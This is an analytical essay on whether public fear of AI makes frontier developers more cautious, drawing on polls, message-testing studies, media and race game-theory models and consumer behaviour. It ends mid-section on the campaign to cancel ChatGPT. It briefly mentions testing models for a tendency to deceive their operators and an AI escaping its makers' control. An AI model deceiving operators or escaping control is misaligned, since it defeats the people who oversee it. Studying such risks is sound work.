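# Does Public Fear of AI Make Developers More Cautious?

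## The claim, the public's fears and what would count as caution

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now familiar to the public and, in the United States and much of Europe, distrusted. Most Americans think it is developing too fast, and most expect it to leave the country with fewer jobs. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, known as frontier developers, decide what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. Many people assume that the companies make these decisions more carefully when they know their products frighten people.

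The claim that public fear makes AI developers more cautious is about cause and effect, and it could fail in several ways. People may be afraid but do nothing about it. They may act, but developers may respond only with a press release. Or developers may become more careful for other reasons, and would have done so without any public fear.

### Why fear might restrain a developer, and why it might not

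The best argument that public fear makes developers more cautious is that it encourages people who already have some leverage over them to use it. This could happen even if executives ignore opinion polls. An engineer who takes a safety complaint to a newspaper risks their career, and that risk seems more worthwhile when readers are likely to care. Editors decide what to publish in much the same way. The American journalists who exposed the industrial trusts around 1900 wrote for readers who already resented the trusts. Their articles deepened that resentment, and Theodore Roosevelt's antitrust campaign drew on it.

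Fear also makes companies say reassuring things. Such statements are easy to make, but they give critics, investors and regulators something to hold the company to, and most executives find it uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and doing another. BP adopted the slogan "Beyond Petroleum" around 2000 but remained an oil company. Defenders of the argument answer that nobody was going to shut BP down, so the realistic alternative to the slogan was no concession at all. ExxonMobil, after years of refusing, published a report on its climate risks in 2018 because shareholders had pressed for one.

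Public opinion also acts through politics, where it is better at stopping things than at starting them. San Francisco and Boston, for example, barred their own agencies from using facial recognition. When the public is hostile to AI, companies become easy targets for state attorneys general, and legislators at risk of losing their seats can campaign on the issue. Even a failed bill can matter, because a company may expect another attempt after the next scandal and spend money in advance on safety, or at least on public relations.

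In a more ambitious version of the argument, public fear turns into moral stigma. If enough people came to see AI research as shameful, the industry would lose people and companies it depends on. Researchers who are used to prestige and could earn a good living elsewhere in computing would leave. Investors who already avoid weapons and tobacco would avoid AI too, and suppliers would be reluctant to work with the industry. Laws restricting AI would become easier to pass, as bans on chemical weapons did after the First World War. This argument is coherent, but it mostly explains why development would slow, and slower developers are not necessarily more careful. The first researchers to leave would also be those who mind the stigma most, and they are plausibly the ones a safety-minded public would want to keep.

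Skeptics argue that training a frontier model takes more computing than any charity or cautious founder can pay for, so the money comes from large technology companies and big investors who expect a return. These backers will not put billions into a developer that might shelve its model for the public good. A developer that tries to put caution first therefore loses its funding and staff to one that does not, and only companies that maximize profit remain at the frontier. The skeptics' favorite example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest backer, offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed, and within days he was back. On this view, a company keeps its internal safety rules only while they cost it little, and public pressure produces only signals of caution.

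The skeptics concede more than they seem to, because even a company that cares only about profit will respond to public fear if it loses customers or staff, gets sued or is denied building permits as a result. It will also make its product safer without any pressure if buyers want a reliable product. The disagreement is therefore only about whether public fear ever becomes expensive enough to matter, and whether taking more care is then the cheapest response, since it often costs less to just appear careful.

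### Five terms

Arguments about this subject go wrong when people stretch "fear" and "caution" to suit their case, so both words and three related terms need fixed definitions.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public fear | Worry about AI among people who do not build it, as polls measure it or as protest, complaint and voting show it | A parent tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast |
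| Salience | How much an issue weighs with people against other issues when they vote, buy or complain | The same parent votes on grocery prices |
| Caution | A change in what a developer builds, tests or releases that costs it something, lasts, and is open to checking from outside | A developer holds back a finished model for three months while outsiders test it |
| Reputational theater | Visible gestures toward safety that leave building, testing and release decisions as they were | A developer appoints a safety council that has no say over releases |
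| Competitive secrecy | Withholding information about models, tests or incidents to avoid criticism or to protect a lead over rivals | A developer stops publishing a test that its models have begun to fail |

The definition of caution is deliberately strict. A developer that gives up nothing by making a change might have made it anyway, and if outsiders cannot check a change, they cannot tell whether the developer made it or only claimed to. The drawback is that the definition excludes the real care some developers surely take in private.

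### How afraid people are

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization in Washington, has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The figures below come from its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More excited, all adults | More concerned, all adults | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
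|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly the whole rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, but according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), only that first survey used the longer wording. The shorter question drew almost the same answer in December 2022 as in 2021, so the wording cannot explain the jump.

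The total share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has hardly changed since 2023, while the models have improved enormously. If developers have grown steadily more cautious over those three years, the amount of public fear can't explain it alone, because that amount stayed level. Fear could still have contributed, since it can lead to more and more laws and lawsuits over the years without growing itself. Concern also shifted in opposite directions by age, rising from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and falling from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

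Other questions show different trends. In the survey behind Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), run with Bentley University, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Another 52% see equal harm and good, and only 9% see more good. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the last year. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. So American fear is either flat or rising quickly, depending on the question and the starting year, and young people are growing more negative on both measures.

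Recent polls agree closely that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held this view in February, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted faster development. YouGov (2026) found 71% on a similar question in early May, and its poll ending June 1 found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said "too quickly." The Associated Press and the research center NORC ran the most recent of these polls. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported its results as 64% for "too fast," 27% for "about right" and 8% for "too slow." Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and 16% did, which probably explains some of the differences in the smaller percentages. The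 share who think AI is developing too quickly is similar across the polls.

Americans also want their government to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten think it should prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half say the same about promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Voters in both parties lean the same way on AI, and few people think either party handles it better. That combination is unusual in American politics. It could mean that a law would pass easily, or that no politician has much to gain by fighting for one.

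Attitudes differ in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, cites an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted in spring 2025. In the poll, 52% said that AI products made them nervous. Nervousness had risen, but so had the share who said the products had more benefits than drawbacks, from 55% a year earlier to 59%. North Americans and Europeans were generally more nervous and less excited than others. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in each country were nervous. Nervousness rose most in India, by 14 percentage points in a year.

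Trust in government varies even more. In Stanford HAI's comparison, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and the share in Singapore was 81%. Even so, more Americans thought federal rules would not go far enough (41%) than thought they would go too far (27%).

These differences allow a rough test of the assumption. If public fear produces caution, a developer in Beijing should feel much less pressure to be cautious than one in San Francisco, and should act less cautiously unless something else makes up the difference.

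Most of this evidence concerns opinions, which are the easiest thing for pollsters to collect. In their research review, *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) separate what people think about AI from what they feel and what they do, and warn that none of these translates directly into the others. Most of the survey questions in the database they used are about what people think. Behavior can even move in the opposite direction from opinion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that Americans' use of AI was rising as their view of it soured.

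### How little the fear weighs

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, so an issue has to be on a person's mind already. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration. Only 1% named "Advancement of computers/technology," the category that would include AI. The figure had not been higher at any time that year. In the monthly figures that Gallup (2026) published for January to July, it reached 1% only in April and was otherwise below half a percent.

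Some worry about AI may be counted under other categories. A person who expects to lose a job to software might answer "unemployment," and a person angry about a data center might answer "the environment" or "energy." But in September only 1% named unemployment, 1% the environment and less than half a percent energy. Even if all of these people, and everyone who named technology, had AI in mind, the total would be only about 3%. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

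The 1% does not prove that AI cannot decide a vote, because the open question favors whatever people put first and misses what they would put third or fourth. Healthcare got only 3% on it in September. Yet when Gallup asked voters about their priorities for the November congressional elections, healthcare led the list together with the economy and the war with Iran, as Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

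There is little sign that senior congressional staff saw AI as a whole as a major issue for voters in 2026. In an April poll for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), they picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. The cost of living was on 93% of the lists and health care on 37%. AI and data centers, counted as a single item, were on 6%, with hardly any difference between the parties' staffs. The poll came before the autumn campaign, in which data centers became prominent in several major races, as Ortutay and Sanders noted. Still, lawmakers have little reason to spend a year on an issue that so few of their senior staff expect to be among the most important to voters.

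AI also has low salience outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change.

### What people fear, and what would make them act

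Fears about jobs are widespread. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year before. Most people expect others to lose their jobs, which may partly explain why the fear is common but has low salience.

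Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% of respondents in the five-country survey were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69% worried that a child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. People give the firmest answers about local harms. Jones (2026) reports in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their own area, and 48% oppose it strongly.

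Trippenbach and colleagues tried to measure people's willingness to act on their concerns about AI, which is different from how worried they are. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it).

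Each respondent saw four of the messages, chosen at random, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated the exercise 15 times with new sets of four. On average, a respondent saw each message about three times. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as very important, as they tend to do when a survey allows it. A message scores above zero if people pick it as best more often than as worst.

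Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Results for the three messages about children varied less than those for any other theme, so the subject seems to work however it is phrased. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People tended to reject messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

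Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The test supports their ranking of themes better than their advice. Nobody in the test signed a petition or called a representative. The scores are relative, so some theme had to finish last even if all six would have moved people. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one message could change the result. Without a single line about an AI therapist, the mental-health theme would have scored zero instead of below it. The focus groups also cast some doubt on campaigning about jobs, because people cared deeply about them but seldom saw the danger as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

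The moderate result for weapons suggests that catastrophic risks can move people. A machine that escapes its makers' control is harder to picture than a bomb or an engineered plague, which may be why that risk moves them less.

Search records are broadly consistent with this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through two years of open letters, summits and expert warnings. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

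Public pressure over one harm need not make developers more careful about another. A company criticized over children's safety can verify ages, cut off long conversations and close its companion features to minors. These are real changes and may lose it users, but they have no bearing on whether it tests its next model for the ability to help make a biological weapon or a tendency to deceive its operators. Anger about a data center is even less related to such testing, since the company can respond with a different site or a better deal on electricity.

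Fear of job losses did best in the message test, but it is the fear that developer caution addresses least. More testing cannot relieve it, because a safe, reliable model threatens more jobs than an unreliable one. A developer that responded to this fear with more caution in the ordinary sense might therefore make job losses more likely. Slower deployment, taxes or retraining would help, but most of those decisions belong to governments and employers.

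Some advocates still expect outrage over one harm to make developers more cautious about others. Outrage can create a regulator, a legal duty or a safety team, and any of these may later address dangers that the public never thought about. This happens with other technologies, but it needs its own evidence, since a developer's prompt response to a scandal about teenagers doesn't show that its caution will extend to other dangers.

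### Telling fear's effect from everything else

If developers become more careful as public fear rises, that doesn't show that the fear caused the caution, because stronger models and visible incidents (reported events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) alarm both the public and developers. Developers may become alarmed first, since they usually see what a model can do before anyone else does.

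Pew's figure jumped between December 2022 and August 2023. In those months the public got used to ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. A new safety measure from that summer could have come from public fear or from the same worry that made the executives sign, and their signatures may have added to the public's fear.

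In the autumn of 2026, it was still hard to tell whether public fear was influencing developers or the reverse. Ortutay and Sanders reported both the 64% who think AI is developing too fast and that leaders of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. The executives may have been responding to public opinion, the public may have been responding to the executives, or both may have been responding to the same models.

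We have to study this question through particular decisions, because no experiment can show how developers would have acted in 2023 if the public had been calmer. Preferably, these are decisions where two developers faced the same fear and acted differently, or where one developer faced an outcry over one danger but not another. Four questions help to sort these decisions.

1. What came first? If the developer planned the change before the outcry, the outcry did not cause it, though it may have hurried it along. The reverse order proves less than one would like. Companies also act ahead of a scandal that they can see coming, and then fear has worked before any poll could register it.

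2. What did it cost? Lost revenue, a later release, a feature that users liked and the company withdrew: these suggest that something pushed. A new web page about responsibility suggests very little. Cost also separates caution from theater more reliably than the developer's own account of its motives.

3. Did it last? Public attention moves on within weeks. A safeguard that disappears with the headlines was a response to the headlines. One that is still in place a year later, when a rival has released a stronger model and nobody is asking about it, has become part of how the company works.

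4. Did the developer have another sufficient reason? It might have feared a lawsuit, lacked the computing power to serve the model, wanted a more reliable product for business customers, or frightened itself with its own test results. A reason is sufficient if it would have produced the same decision with no public pressure at all. This is the hardest of the four to answer from outside, because companies rarely publish their deliberations, and a developer that held back a model for lack of computing power has every incentive to call it prudence. Some of the other reasons are public fear in disguise: a lawsuit may exist only because a jury is likely to be angry. In such a case fear deserves part of the credit, and the lawsuit is the route by which it reached the company.

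## Models of when bad publicity makes safety pay

Economists and game theorists have used models to try to work out when the risk of a scandal makes care more profitable than carelessness. These models are simplified markets in which companies, users and sometimes journalists do whatever benefits them most. They can show what would have to be true for publicity to affect real companies at all, but they can't measure how strong the effect is.

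### A worked example

A hypothetical developer can gain *b* by cutting its testing short. If it does, journalists expose it with probability *q*, and exposure costs it *R* in lost customers, lost contracts and legal expenses. Its expected loss is *q* × *R*, so it cuts testing short when *b* is greater than that.

| Situation | *b* | *q* | *R* | *q* × *R* | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
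| Starting point | 100 | 0.2 | 300 | 60 | Cuts testing |
| Reporting improves | 100 | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | Tests fully |
| A rival launches | 200 | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | Cuts testing |

Public fear can raise *R*, because frightened customers leave sooner, and *q*, because editors assign reporters to subjects that worry their readers. Public fear is the same in the last two rows, but the developer goes back to cutting tests once a rival's launch makes delay more expensive. The developer would stop cutting tests again only if the loss rose above 400 or the chance of exposure rose above two in three.

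### News coverage in place of a regulator

In the example, the loss *R* is simply assumed. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) modelled a market in which the loss comes from users' decisions, and asked whether news coverage could keep products safe without a regulator. One of their motivating cases was Google's AI search feature, which in 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Google adjusted the feature after the story spread.

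The players are creators, who make AI products, and users. In each round, one user meets one creator, whose product is either safe, which costs extra to make, or unsafe. The user must adopt or refuse the product without knowing whether it is safe. In the paper's examples, the creator earns 0.4 from adoption whether or not the product is safe. The user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. If the user refuses, neither earns anything, but a safe creator still bears the extra cost.

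Users follow one of four rules: adopt everything, refuse everything, trust a careful news outlet, or trust a careless one. The careful outlet investigates creators and charges its readers. In most runs, it is right 90% of the time. The careless outlet is free but guesses at random, so it is right half the time.

The players in this market don't plan ahead. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues start with a mix of strategies and let those that earn more than their group's average become more common, much as businesses copy what works for their competitors. They modeled this with equations for very large populations, then checked the results in simulations of 100 users and 50 creators. The simulated players compare earnings with one another, tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

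The payoffs yield a simple condition for when safety pays. Users who adopt everything reward safe and unsafe creators alike, users who refuse everything reward neither, and coin flips don't distinguish between them. That leaves the careful outlet's readers. They adopt a safe product 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, a gap of 80 percentage points. Safety therefore pays when

share of careful readers × (2 × accuracy − 1) × value of a sale > cost of safety.

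If a sale is worth 0.4 and safety costs 0.1, about 31% of users have to be careful readers for safety to pay. If safety costs 0.2, about 63% do. Less accurate outlets condemn careful creators more often, so the reward for being safe at 60% accuracy is only a quarter of what it is at 90%.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that safe development can fail because reporting is unreliable, news is expensive or safety is expensive. In their main runs, creators always ended up unsafe once safety cost more than about 0.25 or careful news more than about 0.35, and safe development needed more accurate reporting as either cost rose. The safety limit is more than 60% of the value of a sale, but it comes from a market where no user ever leaves a careful creator for a faster one, so creators pay for safety without losing market share.

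Even when coverage works, it tends to undermine itself, because users benefit from careful news only while the market has both safe and unsafe creators. In an example where following the news lowers a user's payoff by 0.05, the payoffs imply that users do best as careful readers when roughly 30% to 88% of creators are safe. Above that range they do better to trust everyone, and below it to refuse everyone. So as products get safer, users stop following the news, creators start to exploit the trusting users, and news becomes valuable again. These cycles appeared in both the equations and the simulations. If real markets work this way, caution that depends on press attention will rise and fall with that attention.

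Some markets never reach the cycle. In one example, a market that started with half its creators safe kept cycling, while one that started with 45% collapsed, ending with every creator unsafe and no users adopting. Of about 1.17 million starting mixes, 38.6% collapsed. This share doesn't predict how likely collapse is for AI, because real markets don't start from a random mix. In the smaller simulations, random experimentation also let populations recover from the collapse.

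### Reporters and regulators with interests of their own

The outlets in that market never change how they work, which is convenient but unrealistic. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), a companion model by many of the same researchers, makes commentators and regulators players too. A commentator can spend resources investigating or simply guess. Correct recommendations improve its reputation and wrong ones damage it.

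Commentators face the same kind of calculation as the developer in the worked example. Investigating is worthwhile when its cost is less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who listen, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the reputation at stake. If everybody listens and guesses are wrong half the time, the reputation at stake has to be worth more than twice the cost. In the model, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development spread when the reward for accuracy was too small.

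The results also depended on whom the commentators investigated. When they reliably exposed unsafe developers, developers acted safely, and regulators stopped spending money on enforcement because there were few violations left to catch. When commentators investigated the regulators instead, strong regulation survived under a wide range of conditions, and the threat of penalties made developers act safely. Good coverage of developers can therefore leave a country without a working regulator, which is a problem if the coverage later declines.

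In both models, commentators are rewarded only for being right, which is probably too optimistic. An anxious public may pay for alarming stories whether or not they are accurate. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that they left out bias and that biased outlets may be more profitable. Fear could then lead to both more investigations and more false accusations, and the false accusations weaken developers' incentive to be careful.

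Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play the four roles in single-round games. The results partly matched the equations. Commentators investigated when the reward for accuracy was high enough, and developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them. These results add little evidence about real commentators and developers, because the models only picked "Option A" or "Option B" from a list of payoffs and faced none of the pressures of running a newspaper or answering to investors.

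### Who pays for safety in a supply chain

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot that runs on a large provider's model. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may get the blame. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyzed who then pays to prevent such accidents.

The market has one provider and several competing firms. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and competes for customers. More safety training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every firm, though less per example than a firm's own data, which fits its business. Only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

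Competition pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's combined profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, but some of those sales come from its rivals and are no gain for the industry. Under Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm that reduces its own accident costs gains about 2.3 times as much as the whole industry does. But competition also shrinks profits, which gives firms less reason to invest in anything, including safety.

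The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, even if the only goal is to maximize the industry's total profit. Its safety work benefits all its customers, but it earns money only from access fees, and bargaining over those fees gives it only part of the benefit. If it charges a subscription fee and has half the bargaining power, it collects about half of what the work is worth to the firms but bears the whole cost. The firms would together pay more for a safer model, but each one negotiates its fee separately.

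Bad publicity in this market amounts to a higher cost per accident, which Tsoy finds raises total safety investment. So a travel agency's angry customers can lead the provider to make the underlying model safer, though only part of the pressure reaches the provider. A minimum safety standard also works, but a very strict one can drive firms away from the technology or the provider out of the market.

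The assumption that providers suffer no reputational loss fits a little-known supplier better than OpenAI, whose name is on the chatbot most people have heard of, but an extension that makes the provider liable for accidents gives similar results. A more serious limitation is that Tsoy considers only small, frequent errors that more data can fix, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Fame can also put a careful company at a disadvantage. In *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), an established company risks its reputation if its model misbehaves. A newcomer with few users attracts less scrutiny, so it can settle for less safety and needs much less data to enter the market. Public anger that falls only on famous companies may therefore move some business to companies that get less scrutiny.

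### Races in which the winner takes everything

None of these markets involves a race to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known model of such a race. In it, several teams are trying to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

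A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its enmity: a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. More enmity always raises the risk of disaster, and more teams usually do. The risk falls when capability varies widely between teams, because skipping precautions then does little to help a team win.

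The surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for three races.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

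In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When everyone knows everything, the leader takes as many precautions as it can while staying out of the runner-up's reach. Its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it takes 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A close race is therefore very dangerous, even if the leader would much rather be careful. More knowledge generally increases the risk, but in the last row, where enmity is low and capability counts for little, full knowledge is safer than knowing only one's own capability.

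This race has no customers, journalists or courts, so public fear could act only by changing the conditions of the race. If fear leads to demands that companies publish how capable their models are, it could raise the danger. But this result applies to knowledge of capability, and a company that publishes its safety tests gives rivals and the public different information, which might help them agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust such agreements need.

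*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines a newer version of the information problem, in which a laboratory has found evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning lets others prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up if it thinks this is likely enough. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they keep quiet more often. Outside rewards for warnings, which could include public praise, lead to more warnings but can also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

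Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce that risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke the rival. The laboratory would suffer from the accident too, so it would stay silent if it didn't expect a warning to reduce the risk. Outside rewards can break this guarantee, because a laboratory may then issue a warning for the reward even if doing so raises the risk.

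Other recent papers model when companies would slow down on their own. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a critical market size for artificial general intelligence (AGI), companies race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines a more hopeful possibility, in which the leading company gets a certain distance ahead of what safety research can handle, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. Public opinion has no direct role there either, because the companies pause out of self-interest.

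### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other person. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

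Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, in which a player who won or tied lost everything earned in the race. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who did so half the time faced half of that. This risk is the closest equivalent in the experiment to the expected loss in the worked example.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting data, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%. They didn't. Nor did a separate test of people's appetite for risk predict how they played. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did play less safely than the other two. (One figure caption states the opposite, but the test statistics and the accompanying model agree on this direction.)

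The rules may explain why the higher penalty made no difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, playing one unsafe round turns a tie into a win, which doubles the prize. That round adds about 7 percentage points of risk when the maximum risk is 60%, and 10 points when it is 90%. Few people would change their choice because of that difference.

The rival's behavior was a better predictor. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were slightly more than twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is thinner. Players who had fallen behind took more risks in some analyses, but this result depended on which other variables the researchers included, and the simplest analysis gave weak evidence of the opposite. All of these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment should confirm them before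 anyone relies on them.

The players also had no reputation to lose and could harm nobody but themselves, so the experiment can't show whether public anger would have restrained them. It does suggest that a penalty has to be large compared with the gain from a little cheating, and that one company's carelessness can spread to its rival.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. The language models tended toward extreme strategies and varied less than people did. In the looser role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. Both results fit the race models, although role-players may behave well or badly because they think the exercise calls for it.

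### What the models leave out

In the media model, somebody has to discover that a particular product is unsafe. Much public fear, such as the worry that AI is moving too fast or will take jobs, isn't about a particular product. A user who refuses all AI takes as much business from a careful creator as from a careless one, and so gives neither a reason to change. Likewise, in the worked example, if public hostility lowers the developer's payoff by 50 whatever it does, its decision stays the same. An audit that finds errors in a named company's face analysis product is much closer to what the media model requires. General fear can still matter by making customers react more strongly to a specific fault, or by leading to new laws.

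Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also leave out harm to anyone other than the person using the product. Someone whose voice a scammer clones is usually not the voice-cloning company's customer and can't punish it by leaving, while the customers who can leave may be satisfied. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so beyond a certain point a bigger disaster adds nothing to *R*. If an AI system killed most of humanity, there would be no public backlash to punish its developer.

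Finally, the careful readers in the media model always act on what they read. Real users may read about a scandal and disapprove but keep using the product, because their employer pays for it or because it holds years of their work. Suppose safety costs 0.1 and 40% of users follow careful news, so a creator does better by being safe. If half of those users ignore the news when they choose a product, only 20% of users still reward a safe creator, and safety is no longer the better choice. The Quinnipiac poll found that Americans were using AI more while liking it less, which suggests that such users may be common.

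## Customers and investors

People who worry about AI could hurt its developers directly by refusing to buy from them or invest in them, but so far there is little sign of either. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion in all of 2025 (Slashdot, *Anthropic Files to Go Public*, 2026) and nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (the commentator Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Meanwhile, Americans' view of AI was getting worse, according to Gallup's yearly surveys.

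Anthropic's biggest customers are companies, so its growth doesn't prove that worried consumers are staying. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study of card records from 174 million American consumers, about 2.9% of whom paid for at least one major AI service in April 2026. Since about half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, the great majority of worried people have no subscription to cancel. If they delete a free app, the developer loses no subscription revenue.

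### Why worried people keep using AI

Job seekers may feel they have as little choice about using AI as employees whose company pays for it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* mentions a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive in the job market, even if it conflicted with her ethics. She is only one example, but her reasoning suggests that the fear of job losses, which did best in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, may not hurt sales, because people who expect AI to make jobs scarce have a reason to get good at using it.

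Many of the most worried people aren't customers. Anthropic found in a survey that 70% of people who don't use AI worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may reassure people, but people who were less worried to begin with may also be quicker to start using it. More than half of the daily users kept using AI despite their worry about job loss.

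People can also dislike an industry without giving up its products. The Harvard researchers found that consumers increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes, and are much less loyal to any one provider than to AI itself. An angry customer can therefore easily punish one company by switching to a rival, but would have to give up AI to punish the whole industry. A boycott is most likely to work when one developer does something that a rival has just refused to do, as happened in February 2026.

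### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to cancel ChatGPT, began over grievances mostly unrelated to the dangers of AI. An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, called ChatGPT President Trump's biggest tech donor and a facilitator of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political fund.

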